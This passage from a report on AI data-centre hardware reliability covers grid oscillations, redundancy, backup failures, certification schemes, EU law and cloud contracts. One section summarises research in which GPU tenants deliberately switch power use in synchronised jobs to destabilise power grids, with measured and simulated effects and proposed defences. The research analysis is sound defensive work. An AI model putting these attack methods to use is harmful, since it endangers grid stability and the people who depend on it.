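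Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) worked out the cause from measurements, because Dominion had no accurate model of its customers' equipment. The voltage had been dipping briefly once a second, perhaps because of a data centre's working cycle. Each dip set off a voltage oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz. As conditions on the grid changed, these oscillations took longer to fade, and eventually they stopped fading. Most likely, a controller then hit its built-in limits and swung between them, which produced the steady 14.7 Hz oscillation. The owner confirmed that this oscillation came from the input stage of its UPS units, which are meant to protect the servers from grid disturbances.

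Engineers can easily misread the data, as a later case shows. In July 2025, after a power line went out of service, Dominion saw swings of 10–15 megawatts at 0.4 Hz and suspected another instability. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced them to the normal working cycle of a 100-megawatt data centre. The swings had begun before the outage, which only forced them onto one line. They had no relevant effect on the nearest power station, because the network beyond that line spread them out. This is reassuring about one site of moderate size, but it is weak evidence about a gigawatt site on a weaker grid.

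*From Grid to Chip* lists other oscillations linked to data centres, at about 23 Hz in Texas, 11 Hz at a Meta site and 1 Hz in the Midwest.

### Tenants who make the power swing on purpose

Anyone who rents a GPU controls how much power it uses. Two papers from 2026 are about whether a customer could use that control to attack the grid without hacking anything.

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) assumes that an ordinary tenant has many GPUs near a power supply that depends heavily on solar. The tenant runs a program that switches rapidly between heavy computation and idling, or hides similar switching in the training of a language model. The tenant aims to excite the electronics that connect solar panels to the grid, which respond strongly at certain high frequencies.

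Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rented Oscillations*, assume a richer attacker who uses forged identities or stolen credit cards to get around rental limits. This attacker rents whole machines in one region and runs inefficient training jobs that cycle in step a few times a second. Each job looks like the work of a careless programmer.

| | *Bit2Watt* | *Rented Oscillations* |
|---|---|---|
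| Measured on real hardware | GPU power changing up to 6,000 times a second; on an 8-kilowatt test bed with six GPUs, voltage ripple inside the UPS rose from 0.45% to 2.82% | GPU power following commands up to about 5 Hz; a 0.2-volt swing about 1 km from a supercomputer |
| Real hardware joined to a simulation | None | 9 kilowatts of servers, scaled up to a 1-gigawatt site on a model of the Saudi grid |
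| Only modelled | 1,000 GPUs on a 1-megawatt supply with 90% solar and similar sources: 46.8% current distortion and instability; 81% of demand lost on a model of the European grid | Generator controls reaching their limits and amplifying the swings |
| Proposed defence | Watching for synchronised jobs; batteries, supercapacitors and filters | Identifying the jobs responsible and changing their timing |

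The measurements in *Bit2Watt* show that a tenant can modulate a GPU's power very quickly and disturb a small UPS. The evidence for the paper's more alarming figures is much weaker. The 46.8% distortion assumes that all 1,000 GPUs switch at exactly the same time. Their combined power in the simulation's printed formula also varies between 250 and −150 kilowatts, which would mean that the GPUs feed electricity back into the grid for part of every cycle. The European blackout scenario starts from a disturbance of 2% of total demand, or several gigawatts, far more than 1,000 GPUs could cause.

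Alexakis and colleagues object that a data centre's power electronics absorb most of the fast changes before they reach the wider grid. Results from the *Bit2Watt* test bed partly support this. The server power supplies removed much of the high-frequency signal, but the UPS turned some of what remained into slower distortion. Ji and colleagues also found that routine monitoring would probably miss the attack, because a typical rack meter takes only one reading a second.

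The slower swings in *Rented Oscillations* pass through the converters more easily, so they are the more plausible danger to a large grid. The supercomputer test, which the machine's owners had authorised, used ordinary processors because the GPUs were not yet available. Its effect was less than 0.1% of a 230-volt supply, but the attackers controlled only a small share of the machine, whereas they controlled every server in the simulated gigawatt site.

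An attacker would struggle to rent enough GPUs to swing demand by 100 megawatts, which would take about 167,000 of them at 600 watts each. At $2.99 per GPU per hour, the top of the price range that Ji and colleagues quote, they would cost about $500,000 an hour, if that many were available to rent in one region. A hostile government could pay that but would have trouble going unnoticed.

The same swings could also arise by accident. Alexakis and colleagues modelled a rental site where three large jobs with slightly different rhythms accounted for 40% of demand. Total demand still swung by 29% of its average as the jobs drifted in and out of step, compared with 12% when many small jobs shared the load.

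The defence therefore helps whether or not there is an attacker. The operator slows the jobs to a common rhythm and then delays some of them, so that one group calculates while another waits. With two identical jobs that each work half the time, a delay of half a cycle would keep their total power draw constant. In the gigawatt experiment, retiming cut the typical swing from 199 to 31 megawatts. In a simulation of two large sites, one job had to run 6% slower. The defence needs no new equipment, but the operator must be able to delay its customers' work.

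### Two sites and one fault

A second site is the usual answer to the loss of the first, and its value depends on what the two share. Suppose each site works 99.9% of the time, so that it is down for 8.8 hours a year, and either can carry the whole load. If they fail independently, the share of time when both are down is

0.001² = 0.000001, or 32 seconds a year

Now suppose that a tenth of each site's downtime comes from faults in a grid that both use. Those faults stop both sites at once, and only the rest is independent:

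0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.000101, or 53 minutes a year

The shared fault makes the service unavailable for about 100 times as long, even though each site is as reliable as before. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A third site on the same grid would remove only the few seconds of downtime caused by independent failures and leave the other 53 minutes.

In July 2024, a routine fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect 1,500 megawatts of demand across 25 to 30 substations. PJM, which runs the grid there and in a dozen other states, reports that data centres using nearly 3,900 megawatts switched to their own generators after another routine disturbance on 22 July 2026 (PJM, 2026).

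PJM did not report any service outages, so the backup power apparently worked, but every site was relying on it at the same moment. If 39 sites of 100 megawatts each switch over, and each has a 1% chance that its backup fails, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^39, or 32%. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, warns in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that such events take seconds and leave little or no time to react. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July the US energy regulator ordered mandatory standards for data centres. In November, PJM proposed rules to keep large computing sites connected during disturbances.

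Backup equipment has caused serious outages. On 29 March 2025, a Google Cloud zone in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power, and the batteries in its uninterruptible power supply (UPS) failed when they should have taken over. The disruption lasted six hours and ten minutes, according to Google's incident report. Engineers restored power by routing the generators' output around the UPS.

On 26 September 2025, a backup battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out. More than 600 government systems went down, many because staff switched them off to protect them. A cloud drive used by civil servants lost 858 terabytes of files that had no outside copy. Restoring all the systems took about three months.

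Cooling can fail as suddenly as power. In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data centre near Chicago stopped trading on the CME, a large futures exchange, for more than ten hours. AI racks leave less time to react because they produce so much heat in so little space.

War can disable several sites in a day. On 1 March 2026, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. It warned that recovery would be slow and advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that one accident cannot stop them all, but the strikes disrupted two of the three zones in the Emirates at once.

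A customer who pays for two sites should therefore ask which substation, grid, cooling water and fuel supplier each depends on. Copies of the model and its data also need to be far enough apart that one fire, flood or attack cannot reach both. The distance adds a few milliseconds to each answer, which a hospital reading brain scans would not notice.

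## Does meeting a standard show that hardware is trustworthy?

A hospital can ask which substation feeds each of its data centres, but it can't put a GPU under an electron microscope or read the source code of the GPU's firmware. It relies on someone else to check most of what is inside the server. The usual evidence of that check is a certificate or a mark on the product, which means the product meets a standard.

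### What a certificate is good for

With certification, one laboratory can spend months attacking a chip, and thousands of buyers who could never do this themselves can use the result. Certification also makes security claims comparable. Any vendor can call a server secure, but a certificate at a named level refers to tests that competitors' products also face.

Two schemes dominate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for encryption equipment, and Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Rekhi and colleagues describe how PQShield, a testing company, links both to kinds of attacker:

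| The product should withstand | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attacks and malformed inputs | Level 1 | EAL1, AVA_VAN.1 |
| "Push button" physical attacks | Software level 2, hardware level 3 | EAL2 to 3, AVA_VAN.2 |
| Expert laboratories | Software level 2, hardware level 4 | EAL4+ to 7, AVA_VAN.5 |

EAL, from 1 to 7, measures how thoroughly evaluators examine the product, and AVA_VAN, from 1 to 5, measures how capable an attacker they imitate. The mapping comes from only one company, but it lets buyers start from the attacker they are worried about. TEE.fail, which used cheap home-built equipment, probably belongs between the last two rows.

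Written requirements also make it easier to hold a manufacturer liable. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under new EU liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026, courts will presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so they could help an injured patient but not a hospital.

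Bad process causes real flaws, which weakens critics' objection that standards check a company's process instead of its product. Dan O'Loughlin of Qualcomm told NIST's 2024 workshop that the most common root cause of vulnerabilities in the company's chips was failure to follow its own processes.

A more serious objection is that a certificate describes one configuration at one time. A FIPS certificate names a particular version of the firmware, so an owner who installs a security update before a laboratory has tested it may have a safer machine but no valid certificate. Attackers also improve, and chips wear out. Many of ByteDance's faulty GPUs apparently wore out after passing their tests. At the same workshop, Lok Yan of DARPA argued that any minimum security baseline needs continual measurement and updating.

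Buyers also have to know which standard to ask for. One participant counted about 300 related standards, and others wondered how a company should choose among them.

### Who checks an AI server

The table covers the main instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Is an accelerator or AI server in scope? | Who assesses it | If a flaw appears after sale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
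| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Both | Usually the manufacturer | The manufacturer must deal with it during the support period | Reporting duties apply; most others start on 11 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Only as part of a high-risk AI system | The system's provider, sometimes with an outside body | The provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
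| Common Criteria | If the maker applies, usually for a security component | A laboratory and a certification body | Reassessment, and possibly loss of the certificate | In use, mostly voluntary |
| FIPS 140-3 | Only the part that does encryption | An accredited laboratory and a US–Canadian government programme | The maker retests a corrected version or may lose the certificate | In use; US federal agencies require it |
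| OCP S.A.F.E. | The firmware of both | An approved security company | Corrected firmware needs a new review | In use, voluntary |

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, including GPU cards and servers. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, check that bought-in components do not weaken its security, and attach the CE mark when the product complies.

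The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes the categories of product that need a stricter assessment. None is for GPUs or AI servers, but some server parts are covered. Network cards, boot firmware and processors with security functions are "important" products, and trusted platform modules are "critical" ones. A server does not take on the category of its parts, so its maker can generally assess it without an outside body, even though the trusted platform module inside it must be assessed by one. A GPU with confidential computing resembles the "important" category of custom chips with security functions, but it probably falls outside that category because its core function is arithmetic.

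Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for as long as they expect people to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. They must also state at the time of purchase when this support will end, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A hospital that plans to keep a server for six years should check that date before buying it.

The Commission's guidance of July 2026 partly addresses the objection about frozen configurations. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that manufacturers have to review whether new threats call for new tests, rather than just repeat the same tests at intervals. They also have to judge the remaining risk against the law's requirements instead of their own costs or appetite for risk. The guidance is not legally binding, and how strictly authorities apply it won't be clear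 for a few years.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. One platform passes the reports to national response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration does not qualify.

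Silent data corruption fits this scheme badly because a worn multiplier can cause it without any attacker. Manufacturers must also report "severe incidents", which need not be malicious. A batch of GPUs that corrupted important data might qualify, though a single worn chip probably would not.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 is closer to the concerns of reliability engineers. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backups and redundancy as ways to achieve this.

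These duties fall on the provider of the AI system, such as the company that sells the hospital its brain-scan model. A GPU alone is not an AI system, but the provider must still take it into account, because a faulty chip can make a model inaccurate in use even if it was accurate in testing.

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the supporting standards, on quality management. Providers therefore have little official guidance on what "appropriate" accuracy means, let alone how many hardware errors it allows.

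If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that act's requirements, it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirement, but not its accuracy and robustness requirements. This doesn't apply to the hospital's model, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices that have their own EU rules.

### Laboratory certificates and firmware reviews

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the manufacturer writes down what the product should resist and what surroundings it is assumed to operate in, sometimes following a template for that type of product. The laboratory then tests the product against this document. If the manufacturer assumed a guarded building, an attack with an interposer on the memory bus does not contradict the certificate. A buyer who reads only the assurance level on the first page could easily miss that assumption.

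The EU's version of the scheme has a procedure for new attacks. Under an amendment on EUR-Lex, the certification body should withdraw the certificate if a product fails a reassessment, and may issue a new one with a different scope. The amendment also updates the documents that evaluators use, to keep up with new threats. Public certificates for whole AI accelerators are hard to find. Certificates for smartcards and encryption devices are much more common.

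FIPS 140-3 applies only to cryptographic modules. A GPU's encryption circuits could be certified under it, but the certificate would not cover the model weights in the GPU's memory or the arithmetic the GPU performs on them.

OCP S.A.F.E. was designed for data centres. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, launched it in 2023 with Microsoft and Google so that each large customer would not have to audit the same firmware separately. The manufacturer hires an approved security company, which reads the source code and signs a short public report containing the firmware's hash. A customer can compare that hash with the one in a machine's attestation. This improves on attestation alone, which shows which firmware is running but not whether anyone independent has examined it. But the manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, and a firmware review doesn't cover the chip's circuits or memory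 cells.

### One card under five instruments

Suppose a company bought an RTX A6000 in August 2025 and switched on ECC, as NVIDIA had just advised. A year later, GPUThor took over an A6000 with ECC on. No update can change the card's memory. An auditor with a checklist could have passed the company's card both before and after the GPUThor announcement, because the card itself had not changed.

| Instrument | Card maker | Cloud provider | User |
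|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, card sold before 11 December 2027 | Report real attacks and inform affected users | No duty | No duty |
| The same, card sold later | Also deal with the flaw during the support period | No duty | No duty |
| AI Act, once it applies | No direct duty | No duty unless it provides the AI system | Monitor the system; stop using it and tell the provider if it may be dangerous |
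| Common Criteria or FIPS 140-3 | Seek reassessment if the certificate covers the flaw | No duty unless a customer requires a certificate | No duty unless its own rules require a certificate |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | No duty, because the flaw is not in the firmware | No duty | No duty |

For the card in this example, the Cyber Resilience Act requires very little of NVIDIA unless someone actually uses the attack. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that the reporting duty then applies even if the maker knew about the flaw before September 2026. If the flaw is in a part from a supplier, such as a memory chip, the maker has to report it to the authorities only if attackers have exploited it in the maker's own product.

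The outcome would be less clear if the company bought a similar card in 2028 and researchers broke its security in 2030. If the card no longer met the law's requirements, the maker would have to correct, withdraw or recall it, "as appropriate". The maker might argue that turning on the IOMMU reduces the risk enough, or that an attack which takes four days to prepare does not meet the law's test of being exploitable "under practical operational conditions". A customer who rents cards to strangers would disagree. No decided cases yet show who would win.

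According to Orrick's summary, a maker may have to change a product's design or intended purpose when available measures cannot deal with a risk. The maker could keep selling the card, but only for running trusted software. This would protect new buyers, but an existing owner would have a card that no longer suited its job.

The cloud provider has no duties under the act as long as it rents out computing time and does not sell the card. Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, requires cloud providers to manage security risks and report significant incidents. It does not require them to stop sharing a particular card, so the customer's protection depends mainly on the contract.

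### What the contract promises

Cloud contracts usually promise uptime. Amazon's standard terms, for example, have promised 99.5% a month for a single virtual machine, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days. If uptime is lower but still at least 99%, the customer gets back 10% of that machine's bill.

The refund can be much smaller than the loss. Suppose a training job uses 100 eight-GPU servers at $3 per GPU per hour, and one server fails for five hours with no spare available. That server's uptime for the month is 99.3%, and a 10% refund on its $17,280 bill is about $1,730. But the customer has paid 100 × 5 × $24 = $12,000 for servers that sat idle.

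Uptime also doesn't measure whether a machine's results are correct. Amazon's terms count a single machine as unavailable when it has no external connectivity, so a server that miscalculates all month can have 100% uptime. Amazon's customer agreement disclaims any warranty that its services will be error-free.

A GPU is easiest to get replaced when its fault is measurable, such as running out of spare memory rows. A GPU that only occasionally miscalculates would be harder to return, because it may pass the manufacturer's own diagnostics.

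Standard contracts rarely require an operator to tell customers when a GPU that handled their work later turns out to be faulty. A hospital with enough bargaining power should ask for this, along with the affected dates, so that it can reprocess the scans from those dates.

Operators also publish little about wrong answers in serving, and chip makers say little about flaws in their chips. O'Loughlin said the severity of the flaws Qualcomm finds has fallen over several generations of chips, but he was wary of disclosing detailed data. Peter Mell of NIST found little public evidence of hardware bugs, compared with thousands of software bugs a year. Hardware may have fewer bugs, but secrecy could also explain the difference.

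Ruiloba Portilla similarly complains that regulators of AI companies rely heavily on what the companies themselves report. He argues that attestation could let outsiders check some of these claims without seeing confidential data. They would be able to check which software ran, but not how often the hardware erred.

### Arguing from evidence

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The hospital's might claim that radiologists can rely on the server to run the brain-scan model as tested, supported by three narrower claims:

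- Outsiders cannot alter the weights. Only the hospital's own software runs on the GPUs, and the management network is isolated.
- The GPUs calculate correctly. The server checks its matrix multiplications and runs a fixed set of old scans every night.
- A breakdown will not delay an urgent scan. Staff have practised switching to the backup server and reading scans without the model.

When researchers publish an attack like GPUThor, the hospital can look for every claim that depended on ECC. A certificate does not let its holder trace the consequences this way. The hospital's claim about the weights still holds because it depends mainly on who can run programs. A cloud company that relied on ECC to keep customers separate would have to find new evidence or stop sharing the cards between them.

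Assurance cases can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, the equivalent document for safety, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found it full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An assurance case is therefore much more convincing if someone independent has tried to find flaws in its argument.

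BS 10754-2, a British standard on assurance cases, is only a proposal, according to BSI's *ICT/3* committee page. An international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, already sets out the general structure of these arguments, but it does not supply the evidence an AI server would need.

### Asking which machine is more trustworthy

A buyer may only need to know how trustworthy a machine is compared with others. Rosenzweig and Wittes (2022), in *How Can One Know When To Trust Hardware and Software?*, summarise the work of an expert group that Intel funded but did not control. The group concluded that it is feasible to compare trustworthiness but never will be to assess it definitively. It recommended looking for transparency, accountability and independent evaluation, and preferring measurable evidence to evidence that a company followed the right procedures.

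This works well for choosing a GPU to rent to strangers. On current evidence, the H100 is a better choice than the A6000, because only the A6000 has a known Rowhammer attack. A new attack could reverse the ranking.

Rosenzweig and Wittes acknowledge that their criteria will often give conflicting results. For example, a company might publish its firmware but refuse to discuss its failure rates. Comparing products also doesn't show whether any of them is good enough. The best server available may still be too unreliable for a hospital that has no backup, so the hospital needs a minimum requirement as well as a ranking.

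### Hardware that people can understand

*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (Speith, Speith and colleagues, 2023) starts from a definition on which a system is trustworthy if it works properly and the person relying on it would be justified in believing that it does. The paper argues that this justification requires information about the chip that the person can understand. It calls the goal "explainable hardware", by analogy with explainable AI.

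Eighteen hardware experts rated how applicable five existing approaches are to different groups of people, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The approaches were manufacturing at trusted domestic factories, standards and certifications, open hardware designs, testing and verification, and physical analysis of chips. None reached a moderate score for end users. Standards and certifications scored highest for that group, at 2.6. The experts also thought that trusted factories and open designs had limited applicability for most groups other than manufacturers, although both are part of the EU's chip strategy.

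The survey is small, and Speith and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks. They also point out that the participants were hardware experts guessing what ordinary users need. The result is still plausible, because a certificate is not much use to a radiologist if reading it requires an understanding of AVA_VAN levels.

Speith and colleagues suggest labels for hardware, like the nutrition labels on food. A GPU's label could state when security support ends, which the Cyber Resilience Act will require sellers to show anyway, and how many flipped bits per block the GPU's memory can repair. A label that also gave the date of the last independent Rowhammer test would have shown the A6000's buyer how old the evidence for ECC was.
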